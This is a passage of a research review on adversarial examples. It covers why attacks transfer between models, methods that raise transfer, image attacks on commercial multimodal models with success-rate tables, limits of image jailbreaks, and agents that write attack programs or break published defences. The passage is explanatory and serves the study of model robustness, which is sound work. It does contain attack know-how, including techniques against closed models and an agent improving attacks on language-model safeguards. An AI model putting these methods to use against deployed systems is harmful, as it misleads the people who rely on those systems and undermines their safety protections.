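Recent work concerns how a network stores its features. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may need to represent thousands of features. It can fit them in by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly changes the reading of others, an effect called interference. These errors stay small in ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many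 together. If 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with "cat", raising each by 0.05 raises "cat" by 0.5.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether overlap between features could explain transfer. They trained small neural networks to say which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, and gave each network a layer with fewer numbers than classes, so the directions representing the classes had to overlap. The adversarial changes found by projected gradient descent closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer was wide enough to keep all the classes perpendicular, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

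They then varied the training data. Features that often occur together tend to end up in directions that interfere little. When the data had no features that tended to occur together, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred between them 5% of the time. When features occurred in pairs, the rate was 33%. When a pattern linked all the classes, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and the rate was 98%.

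Those rates come from the artificial networks only. In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues showed that attacks follow the pattern of overlaps, strongly when the last layer is narrow and weakly when it is wide. They also showed that networks with different starting weights develop similar overlaps, but they did not measure transfer between those classifiers. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

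Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their small artificial models, more superposition made the models easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not vary it directly, so they tested only the effect of adversarial training. By their indirect measure, it reduced superposition there too. They did not test whether adversarial examples transfer between models.

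### Why attacks on internal representations transfer worse

Two networks can compute the same answers from different internal numbers. Gupta and colleagues use this to explain why some attacks don't transfer. For example, one network might turn the input x into a list of internal numbers φ(x) and multiply these by weights w to get its answer. Rotating the internal numbers, and rotating the weights to match, produces a second network that gives the same answer for every input. Any change to the input therefore affects both networks' answers equally.

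If the attacker adds a change to the internal numbers instead, the second network processes it with rotated weights. For a random rotation, the share of the damage that carries over is the cosine between two unrelated directions. Its size is typically 1/√H for H internal numbers, or about 4% when H = 512, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. Here, transfer fails because unrelated directions in high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Changes to the input do transfer in the model Stevinson and colleagues studied, because rotating all the features together does not alter the best change to the input.

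Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the input pixels worked almost as well on new copies as on those they were made for. Changes to the internal numbers mostly failed on new copies, except for some made at the first layer, where the networks have diverged little. The researchers also tested language models, using learned vectors fed directly into the model in place of words. These vectors transferred between versions of one model that had received different additional training, where the cosine similarities between internal numbers were above 0.9, but not between independently developed models, where they were below 0.05.

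This may explain why, in earlier studies, images optimised to make one multimodal model produce harmful text did not work on others, although text written for that purpose often did. Many multimodal models use an adapter, a small network that converts the output of an image encoder into numbers the language model can read. Each model has its own adapter, so an altered image reaches the language model as a change to internal numbers. The explanation covers only models of this type. Altered images did transfer in the attacks on commercial models described earlier, which made one picture pass for another. Those attacks changed what the image encoder recognised, and encoders trained on captioned web pictures may have much more in common than adapters do.

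Some researchers believe the internal representations of large models become more alike as models grow. If they are right, attacks on those representations should begin to transfer as well. Gupta and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

### Which explanations fit together

Most of these accounts describe different parts of the same causal process. Similar training data contain the same predictive features, including some that people don't see. Networks that learn the same features and pack them together in similar ways respond to similar changes in the input, so the cosine similarity between their gradients is well above chance. As a result, their decision boundaries lie close together and their adversarial directions overlap. Because the networks are also nearly linear at larger scales, a formula for one small step is still somewhat informative about larger changes.

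Misleading inputs don't always transfer between vulnerable models, since transfer failed on the digit data. Similarity between the models' boundaries can't fully explain transfer, because transfer works better in one direction than the other.

Researchers still disagree about whether a feature is fragile in itself or because of how a network stores it. In another experiment, which supports the first view, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a much more robust classifier. Stevinson and colleagues support the second view with artificial networks, in which adversarial examples disappeared when each class had its own direction. Gorton and Lewis suggest instead that a network can learn from the relabelled pictures because the small changes switch on interfering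 mixtures of useful features. Settling the matter would require controlling superposition in a full-sized image network while keeping the data fixed, and Gorton and Lewis report that they know of no way to do this.

### How attackers raise transfer

An attacker can make an input more likely to fool another model without knowing which explanation is right, because most techniques for doing so target a term of the formula or the variability of the surrogate's loss.

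The choice of surrogate affects both alignment and variability. Demontis and colleagues recommend strongly regularised surrogates, and Wu and colleagues found that smaller networks were generally better surrogates. But the surrogate must also be accurate. On CIFAR-10, attacks made using LeNet, an old design with 76.9% accuracy, misled two modern networks about 31% of the time, while attacks made using either modern network misled the other 86% to 93% of the time.

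Smoothing the gradient reduces the effect of the surrogate's roughness. At each step, Wu and colleagues added random noise to 20 copies of the current image, computed a gradient for each and averaged them. Averaging mostly cancels features of the loss surface that exist only at one point, and the cosine similarity between the averaged gradient and the target's gradient rises with the number of copies. The noise must be strong enough to smooth the surface but weak enough that the average still describes the surface near the image. In the table, the ordinary search took 100 steps and the smoothed search took five steps of 20 gradients, so both computed 100 gradients.

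| Surrogate | Target | Ordinary search | Smoothed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | 52.5% | 81.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | 62.2% | 82.2% |
| VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 | 24.1% | 49.2% |
| VGG-13 | VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

Smoothing doubled the rate at which inputs made for VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121, but raised the rate in the other direction by only a third. Part of the asymmetry therefore probably comes from roughness in VGG-13's loss. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152 misled each other about equally often with or without smoothing, so not every pair of models is asymmetric.

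Random crops apply the same idea to position and scale. At each step, the program cuts out a random part of the image, enlarges it to full size and computes the gradient from that. Over many steps, this favours changes that alter what the model recognises in the picture over changes that work only at one exact position. The aim is again to raise the cosine and reduce dependence on quirks of the surrogate.

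With momentum, the program keeps a running total of its past gradients and follows the signs of that total. A bump that affects one step has little influence on the total, so the search is less likely to stop at a peak that only the surrogate has. When inputs were made on VGG-13 and tested on DenseNet-121, five steps with momentum succeeded 28.4% of the time, smoothing 44.7%, and both together 60.9%. Smoothing had an advantage in this comparison because it computed 20 times as many gradients.

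Using several surrogates raises the cosine. Suppose every model's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and an unshared part of length 2, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. Any two models then have a cosine of 0.2. Averaging the gradients of four surrogates leaves the shared part at 1, while the unshared parts partly cancel, leaving a combined length of 1. The cosine with the target rises to 0.32. Even with an unlimited number of surrogates, it can't exceed 0.45, because the target's own unshared part remains. In the earlier example, with ε = 1 and a gradient of length 5, four surrogates would raise the damage from 1 to 1.6, and an unlimited number would raise it to about 2.2.

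Adding surrogates can greatly improve targeted attacks, which transfer less easily than untargeted ones. In tests by Wu and colleagues, ResNet-152 ranked the attacker's chosen label among its five most probable 28.1% of the time with two surrogates and 50.4% with four. Extra surrogates made no visible difference in the ResNet18 tests by Gupta and colleagues, but there the surrogates and targets had the same design, and a single surrogate already worked almost as well as direct access to the target.

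The attacker can also increase ε, or use more of it by continuing the search after the surrogate has changed its answer. This moves the input further past the surrogate's boundary, which makes up for the distance between that boundary and the target's. The only term the attacker can't control is the length of the target's gradient, though an attacker who can choose which input to alter can look for a vulnerable one. In the digit tests by Tramèr and colleagues, the average image had 44 independent adversarial directions on the surrogate, and the most vulnerable images had more than 200.

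## How well do transferred attacks work on current commercial models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their multimodal models private, and these models answer in sentences, so an attacker gets neither gradients nor the scores that many query attacks need. Most recent attacks on these models rely on transfer alone. The attacker runs the whole search on open image encoders and then submits the finished picture to the commercial model, so the operator sees one upload instead of thousands of nearly identical queries.

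The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP's image encoder. Suppose the attacker has a photograph of an ostrich and wants a model to describe people riding an elephant. The attacker picks a photograph of an elephant ride as the goal image g, and the program looks for the change δ that will

maximise the average of cos(E(x + δ), E(g)) over the surrogates, with no value in δ further from zero than ε

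E(x) is a surrogate's embedding of picture x. The search uses projected gradient descent, with this cosine replacing the loss for a label, and typically takes 300 steps with ε = 16/255. In an example from Nie and colleagues, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 all describe an altered picture as people riding an elephant, while a person still sees an ostrich.

M-Attack, which Zhaoyi Li and colleagues published in 2025, made this method work well by matching random crops of the picture to the goal image. The paper's title claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Its successors mostly changed what the program matches. FOA-Attack also matches small patches of the two pictures. M-Attack-V2 uses several crops at each step to make the gradient less noisy. MPCAttack adds surrogates trained in other ways, such as an encoder that learned from pictures without captions.

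### O-Attack

Nie and colleagues argue that these methods overfit because they match only the surrogate's final output. They compared the layers of two CLIP models with those of two open multimodal models by checking whether pairs of layers represented the same pictures as similar to each other. Some of CLIP's late layers resembled the multimodal models more than its last layer did. Their method, O-Attack, therefore matches the goal image at several late layers at once. It also favors altered pictures that fit captions of the goal image better than captions of the original. At each step it switches off random parts of the surrogates so that the search can't depend on their exact internal workings.

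O-Attack also penalises disagreement between surrogates, because a change that works equally well on three models is more likely to work on a fourth.

Nie and colleagues tested attacks on 24 target models, using three CLIP surrogates and 1,000 photographs, each paired with a goal image. The table shows the ten models they call frontier commercial models.

| Target model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
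|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 67.8% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 51.4% | 64.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 83.0% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 | 17.0% | 46.3% | 70.6% |
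| Average | 36.2% | 65.5% | 77.1% |

M-Attack-V2 had the best average of the six earlier methods tested. O-Attack beat it by 31 points on GPT-5.4 but by less than 3 on GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5. On the other 14 models, O-Attack averaged 81.7%. Its lowest rate across all 24 models was 49.2%, on ByteDance's Seed 2.0, where no earlier method exceeded 23.4%.

The label "commercial" is loose, since the paper describes Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5 as open-weight. This makes little difference to the result, because the attack never used their weights and the average over the other six models is 76.8%. A more important caveat is that the Claude and Gemini models in the table are not the largest in their families.

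The captions raised O-Attack's average on the first six models in the table from 64.2% to 81.4%. With a single surrogate, the attack averaged 60.0%. Adding a fourth surrogate to the usual three raised the average by less than a percentage point. Each picture took about four minutes on an RTX 4090.

The perturbation budget mattered as much as the method. On the same six models, average success fell from 81.4% with a budget of 16/255 to 67.3% with 12/255 and 47.7% with 8/255. Success against Kimi K2.5 fell most steeply, from 79.7% at the largest budget to 25% at the smallest. The rates for individual models at the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages, so each may come from only 100 pictures.

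### Questions and reasoning

The search is designed to change how a model describes a picture, but an operator may use the model for another task. Nie and colleagues therefore altered 300 pictures and asked six models questions about what the originals showed. Average accuracy, with partial credit for some answers, fell from 60.7% on the original pictures to 16.1% on the altered ones, and the share of exact matches fell from 50.3% to 12.1%. The older M-Attack reduced average accuracy to 29.3%. The test measures how thoroughly an attack hides the original content, not whether the model's answers match the goal image.

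They also tested whether the attack fails if a model reasons for longer before it answers. They tried five settings, from no reasoning to extra-high effort, on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the attack's success rate did not fall consistently on either. On GPT-5.5 it was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high effort. If this test also used about 100 pictures, the six-point difference could easily be chance, so the result is better evidence that reasoning doesn't protect a model than that it makes the model more vulnerable. Reasoning probably doesn't help because the model reasons from its image encoder's output, which the attack has already changed.

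Nie and colleagues also found that such changes can stop commercial models from recognising unsafe images as unsafe.

### What counts as success

For all of these description success rates, a language model rated how similar two descriptions were, as in the DarkLLM tests. An attack counted as a success only if the rating was above 0.5, compared with 0.3 in the DarkLLM tests. Under the model's instructions, a rating from 0.5 to 0.7 means that the descriptions have the same subject but details are missing or the perspective differs, and small differences should be ignored.

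Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, report what happens under stricter cut-offs. Their method, PRAF-Attack, starts with a coarse version of the goal image and adds detail as the search goes on. It also matches intermediate layers, choosing those whose gradients agree best with the overall direction of the attack. With a budget of 16/255, it had these success rates on 1,000 pictures:

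| Target model | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 54.3% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 40.8% | 31.8% | 17.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 29.9% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 50.5% | 41.3% | 25.5% | 7.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 51.4% | 41.9% | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | 60.0% | 49.6% | 30.7% | 9.5% |

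The average over the six models falls from 75% at the usual cut-off to 48% at 0.7 and under 10% at 0.9. O-Attack's rates also fall as the cut-off rises, and on many models they approach zero at the strictest settings. The first column is enough for an attacker who only needs a model to see some dog instead of a panda, but the columns further right are more relevant if the model must see a particular scene, with the right number of people doing the right thing.

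The strictest column probably understates how well the attack works, because a model that describes the same picture twice may mention different details each time. The usual cut-off doesn't seem to let unrelated descriptions through, since an older method in the same test, Chain of Attack, succeeded on 0.0% of pictures for all six models.

Lu and colleagues also measured success without relying on a judge's rating, by giving each goal image three keywords and counting how many appeared in the target model's description. On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded on 91.2% of pictures according to a judge with a cut-off of 0.3. At least one keyword appeared for 81.7% of pictures, at least two for 59.5% and all three for 18.6%. Both measures suggest that the attack usually conveys the main subject but often loses the rest.

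A model's description can also mix what remains of the original image with the goal image. In one of O-Attack's examples, the original shows a motorboat and the goal image shows sheep in a field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described sheep looking out of a red truck with a boat on top, and GPT-5.4 described sheep in a trailer. A high rating for such a description is fair if the attacker wanted the model to report sheep, but a reader might suspect that something is wrong with the picture.

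Success rates from different papers are hard to compare even when the papers use the same cut-off. Nie and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested M-Attack-V2 on 1,000 pairs of pictures from the same two collections, with the same budget and number of steps. The attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 46.5% of the time in the first test and 36.9% in the second. On Gemini 3.1 the rates were 66.7% and 43.8%. The groups may have used different versions of Gemini, and they randomly chose different goal images. O-Attack's lead over PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4, 77.2% to 60.8%, may therefore come partly from differences in testing.

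### How visible is a change of 16/255?

A budget of 16/255 lets every red, green and blue value move by up to 6% of its range. This is about nine times the budget in the panda example of 2014. The search also uses much of what it may use. Wang and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, of 28.2 decibels for PRAF-Attack's pictures. The measure is:

ratio in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(255 ÷ typical change)

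A ratio of 28.2 corresponds to a typical change (the square root of the average squared change) of about 10 of the 255 steps. If every value changed by the full 16 steps, the ratio would be 24.0.

Some of the changes that Nie and colleagues call imperceptible are probably visible. A typical change of 10 steps would probably show as mottling in a clear sky, especially to someone comparing it with the original. When amplified, O-Attack's noise shows outlines related to the goal image. Some target models even mentioned the alteration. Seed 2.0 described one picture as distorted and glitched, and Gemini 3.1 described another as a surreal composite.

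A person can still recognise the original subject, and a casual viewer may well not notice anything wrong. For an attack that has to go unnoticed under close inspection, O-Attack's 47.7% at 8/255 is a better guide than its 81.4% at 16/255.

### Do newer models resist better?

In the test by Wang and colleagues, newer GPT models were harder to mislead. M-Attack's success rate fell from 68.1% on GPT-4o to 23.0% on GPT-5.4, and PRAF-Attack's fell from 92.5% to 60.8%. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the same tendency with an attack that altered both a picture and its caption when the model was asked whether they matched. The small versions of GPT-5 resisted this attack better than the small versions of GPT-4.1.

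The Claude models don't show this trend. PRAF-Attack worked more often on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6. M-Attack succeeded on 14.5% of pictures on Claude 4.5 in the tests by Lu and colleagues, which used a cut-off of 0.3. On Claude 4.6, its success rate was 43% to 44% in the two later tests, which used a stricter cut-off of 0.5. The stricter cut-off can't explain the higher rate, though other differences between the tests might. Wang and colleagues conclude that updating a model doesn't guarantee that it becomes more robust.

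Models released after the ones O-Attack targeted are also vulnerable. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a new attack, IAU-FOA, on three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each model. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average. MPCAttack, the better of the two earlier methods tested, averaged 45.2%. The comparison did not include O-Attack.

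The improvement was much larger on GPT-5.6 than on the other models. On Luna, success rose from 25.0% with the better of the earlier attacks to 55.7%, compared with gains of 7.3 points on Claude Opus 5 and 9.9 on Gemini 3.7 Flash. O-Attack's largest gain had also been on a GPT model. A new GPT model may therefore resist last year's attacks but still be vulnerable to a new one, so a developer who tests only with published attacks will probably overestimate its robustness.

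Most of these tests send pictures through a programming interface, but *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples that worked in the ordinary browser versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three described one altered picture of a panda as a dog. In another example, some descriptions of a bird only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds. The paper's full title also describes the method as "response-guided", so it may not rely on transfer alone.

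### One pattern for any picture

O-Attack and PRAF-Attack run a new search for every picture, and the patterns found by such searches are hard to reuse on other pictures. When Lu and colleagues added M-Attack's patterns to new pictures, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 91.2% to 3.4%.

They tested their own reusable patterns on 30 new pictures for each of 100 goal images. Patterns trained on 20 sample pictures succeeded on 61.7% of new pictures against GPT-4o, 56.7% against Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% against Claude 4.5. On GPT-4o, the rate was 9.0% with two samples and 42.3% with ten.

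These rates use the lenient cut-off of 0.3. The average similarity on GPT-4o was 0.27, so the successes averaged at most 0.44 even if every failure scored zero. A typical success would therefore fail O-Attack's test. A reusable pattern for an arbitrary goal can work on some commercial models, but it gives the attacker less control over the description than a separate search does.

### Changing a description is easier than controlling behaviour

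An image jailbreak is a picture that makes a multimodal model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues report that they looked for pictures that would work across models and didn't find them. Nie and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that attacks often lose much of their effect on models the attacker couldn't access. *FORCE*, a 2026 paper by Runqi Lin and colleagues, proposes a way to make image jailbreaks transfer better.

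The two results are compatible because the attacks have to do different things to the target model. Once the noise makes the image encoder represent an ostrich as an elephant, the rest of the model processes the image as it would a real photograph of an elephant. Ordinary photographs don't make a model drop its refusals, so a jailbreak can't work just by making the encoder mistake one ordinary image for another. It has to disrupt a particular language model through that model's own adapter, which probably explains why it rarely works on other models.

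This also limits what an attacker gains from changing the description. A photograph of an ostrich that a model describes as an elephant should affect the model's behavior about as much as a real photograph of an elephant would. If the model refuses a harmful request accompanied by the real photograph, it will probably refuse the same request with the altered one. The attack is most useful when a person relies on the model to interpret a picture the same way they do. For example, a shopping assistant might order the wrong product from a photograph that looks right to the customer.

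Using a page of written instructions as the goal image may not get round this limit, even though many multimodal models can read text in pictures. Wang and colleagues report that PRAF-Attack works less well when the goal image contains dense text and the original has strong, contrasting textures. They attribute this to the lack of a clear layout in such goal images. Their search begins with large shapes, and a page of text has few.

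## Can AI agents devise new attacks themselves?

In the attacks on commercial models described so far, researchers decided what the search should match and how, and software then ran the search. Inventing an attack means producing a procedure that nobody had written before, rather than applying a known one to a new input. Much expert work falls between the two. A new defence often stops the standard attacks for some incidental reason, and an expert has to adapt one until it works again.

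### A random search over programs

*Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2021) describes AutoDA, a system that searches for attacks that use only the target model's final label. AutoDA keeps the structure of Boundary Attack, which proposes one picture after another and keeps those that are still labeled wrongly and are closer to the original. AutoDA searches only for the function that proposes the next picture. A fixed rule makes the steps smaller when few proposals succeed and larger when many do.

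The missing function receives the original picture, the closest misleading picture so far, a list of random numbers as long as the picture, and a number for the step size. It can combine them using ten operations:

- adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two numbers
- adding or subtracting two pictures
- multiplying or dividing a picture by a number
- computing the dot product of two pictures, or the length of one

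Programs could have up to 20 operations, which is what Boundary Attack's own function needs in this language.

Most random programs of this kind are useless. To improve the odds, Fu and colleagues started every program with three operations that many human-designed attacks share: computing the difference between the two pictures, the length of that difference and its direction. Two quick checks then removed nearly all the programs. About 45% failed because they ignored one of their inputs, and another 54% because they proposed pictures that were no closer to the original. Only 35 million of the roughly 125 billion programs, or 0.028%, were used to attack a model.

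Testing 35 million programs is possible only if each test takes little computation, so the target was a small network that told aeroplanes from cars and could process more than 60,000 pictures a second on one graphics card. Programs ran in groups of 150, for 100 rounds each on a single picture. The best program in each group then ran for 10,000 rounds on each of ten fixed pictures. Its score was the remaining distance to the original as a percentage of the starting distance. The best program overall scored 1.70%. The winners of the 50 separate searches averaged 1.80%, so the searches found about equally good programs.

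### What the winning program does

The best program uses ten operations, half as many as Boundary Attack's function. Write x₀ for the original picture, x for the current misleading picture, d for the distance between them, and u for the direction from x to x₀, scaled to length 1. Let w be the random numbers multiplied by the step size. The program's ten lines then simplify to:

next picture = x + (w·w + u·w) × (x₀ − x) − d × w

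The last term moves the picture in a random direction, which in so many dimensions is almost entirely sideways. The middle term pulls the picture towards the original. Suppose w has length 0.1 and is perpendicular to u. By Pythagoras's theorem, a sideways step of a tenth of the picture's distance from the original would leave it 0.5% further away. But w·w is 0.01, so the program also moves the picture 1% of the way towards the original, which leaves it 0.5% closer overall.

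A little algebra gives the general rule:

new distance² = d² × (1 − q + q² − c²), where q = w·w and c = u·w

Whenever w is shorter than 1, the new distance is smaller than d, so the program never queries a picture that is further away. Boundary Attack also combines a sideways move with an inward one, but it uses two adjustable numbers to set their sizes, while the new program needs only one.

The rule also explains a failure that Fu and colleagues report. With the original step size of 0.01, w has a length of about 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 picture but about 5 for the larger pictures that Inception v3 takes. The proposals therefore land further away, and the program didn't work on ImageNet until the researchers reduced the starting step size to 0.001.

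Fu and colleagues compared the program with three human-designed attacks, and it clearly outperformed all three below 5,000 queries. With more queries, Sign-OPT, an attack from 2020, did slightly better on some models. For example, with 20,000 queries against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, Sign-OPT succeeded on 60.3% of images, the program on 57.4% and Boundary Attack on 43.1%. The comparison didn't include HopSkipJump. The search found a formula that none of these attacks used, although people had supplied the frame around it and its first three operations.

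### A language model proposes the programs

AutoDA took a lot of preparation because its designers had to create a small programming language, a generator for it and the checks. *L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept AutoDA's frame but used a language model, GPT-3.5, to write the missing function. The researchers described the inputs to GPT-3.5, suggested operations much like AutoDA's, and asked for a novel algorithm. GPT-3.5 wrote ordinary code that an existing test program could run. Guo and colleagues estimate that this reduces the work from one or two months to one or two days.

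The search kept a population of ten programs and improved it over 20 generations. GPT-3.5 wrote new programs by combining pairs of existing ones and sometimes by slightly modifying a single one. Each program attacked eight CIFAR-10 pictures with up to 8,000 queries and was scored by the average size of its final changes to them. The search kept the programs with the smallest changes for the next generation. It involved about 200 programs in total, compared with AutoDA's 35 million. The winning program is short. It moves the current picture part of the way towards the original and adds random noise, with one number controlling the size of both moves.

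In the main test, on 1,000 pictures, an attack succeeded if it misled the target with a change of Euclidean length below 0.5:

| Attack | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 14.7% | 26.2% | 65.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 9.2% | 16.1% | 24.6% |
| L-AutoDA's best program | 0.0% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

The new program probably succeeds late because the search scored programs only on the size of the change after 8,000 queries, so reaching a small change sooner did not improve a program's score. At 5,000 queries, the program's average change was already much smaller than Boundary Attack's (0.62 compared with 1.09), but its changes were nearly always still above the limit.

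The comparison in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. HopSkipJump did much worse than Boundary Attack, although it was designed to use queries more efficiently, so the older attacks may have been run with poor settings. Guo and colleagues also didn't test AutoDA's programs, the most obvious ones to compare against.

### Breaking published defences

In both of these projects, people had prepared everything except one function. An expert testing a real defence gets a research paper and somebody else's code, and has to work out what to do with them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) turns this job into a test for language models.

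To find defences, Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 research papers spanning ten years. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 that seemed to be about defending against adversarial examples, and from these they picked 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of this code would not run even after a few hours of work, often because it relied on outdated software. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which contain defences from the literature rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible.

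For each defence, the agent gets the paper, the code, a working way to run the defended model, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget. It must return altered versions of all 1,000 images that stay within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A defence counts as broken if the defended model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences in early tests. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that follows the steps a human expert would take:

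1. Write a function that passes an image through the defended model and returns the probabilities.
2. Make this function differentiable, so that backpropagation can compute a gradient for the pixels.
3. Check that the gradient is useful by running the fast gradient sign method.
4. Extend the attack to many steps with projected gradient descent.

The second step often takes the most thought. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value before classifying the image. Rounding gives the same result for nearby values, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, though the model may be as easy to mislead as before. An expert would replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In one failed attempt, an agent replaced the difficult part with a made-up gradient that just added up the pixels. The code ran, but the gradient gave no useful direction for an attack.

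The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Among single models, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences.

An earlier version of the paper shows where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences at the time, completed the first step, putting the defended model into a usable form, for 31 of the 51 defences. It completed the second step for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, so half of its 40 failures came at the first step. None of the models tested then broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. These are problems with software more than with the theory of attacks, and they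 explain much of the gap between the exercises and real defences, since the exercises contain the same sort of defences in clean code.

### Had the models seen the answers?

Other researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences, and the models may have been trained on them. Carlini and colleagues argued in the earlier version that this made little difference, because the best agent's success rate on real defences was then only 21% and giving a model the paper that described a successful attack didn't help it much.

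Both arguments depend on how weak the models were. The first weakens as success rates rise, and a better model might benefit from an attack paper that its predecessor couldn't follow. A stronger test would use defences published after a model's training ended. Carlini and colleagues suggest updating the benchmark with new defences, which researchers keep producing.

The scores also predate the models released in 2026. The final paper appeared in July 2025, and the project's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists runs only for models from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main obstacle was working with large bodies of code. Agents have become much better at this since then, so current models would probably score above 37%.

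The benchmark measures whether an agent can do skilled work with known methods, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the agent can invent attacks. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers don't usually count breaking one defence as a contribution to the field. Published attack papers tend to identify a new kind of weakness and use it to break eight or more defences.

### An agent that rewrites attack programs

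In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to improve attack methods. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a program that lets the model write files, run code and submit jobs to a computing cluster. It started with the code and results of 33 published methods that search for text that will make a language model produce a particular output.

The clearest test was a pure optimisation problem. Panfilov and colleagues drew ten tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and the attack program had to find 15 input tokens that would make a language model output exactly those ten. The loss is low when the model gives the required tokens a high probability. A random sequence has no meaning to exploit, so a low loss mostly reflects how well the program searched.

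The agent repeated the same cycle without human help:

1. It read the existing programs and their results.
2. It proposed a new variant and wrote the code.
3. It ran the variant on a fixed set of random sequences with a fixed amount of computation.
4. It read the resulting loss and decided what to try next.

Each new program was added to the library, so later versions could build on it. The run lasted 100 experiments. The agent began with the model Qwen-2.5-7B, and the researchers switched it to Llama-2-7B and then Gemma-7B when progress slowed.

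For comparison, Panfilov and colleagues tuned the 25 best published methods with Optuna, a standard tool that uses the results of earlier trials to choose which numerical settings to try next. They ran 100 trials per method on Qwen-2.5-7B. The agent beat the best of these tuned methods by its sixth experiment, and by version 82 its loss on the practice sequences was ten times lower.

The lead was smaller on new sequences and varied between models. The table shows the average loss for version 82, for I-GCG (the tuned method with the best overall average), and for whichever older method did best on each model.

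| Language model | Agent's version 82 | I-GCG, tuned | Best older method on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.27 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.49 | 3.16 | 3.05 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.33 | 3.27 | 2.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.41 | 1.86 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Average | 1.85 | 2.51 | 2.00 |

The agent had never worked with the last two models, so its large lead on Llama-3-8B is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the models it practised on. On Llama-2-7B, however, version 82 did no better than untuned GCG, a basic method from 2023, although the agent had run 44 experiments on that model. The last column makes the older methods look better than they are, because it picks the best one for each model after the results are known. Even so, someone who chose well among human-designed methods could have come close to the agent's average.

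Panfilov and colleagues also report that programs written by agents succeeded more often than earlier methods against language models with protections. The size of that lead differs between versions of the paper. In one test, the agent's best program has a 100% success rate in both versions, but the best older method's rate is 56% in the ICML conference abstract and 82% in the current version.

### Research or tuning?

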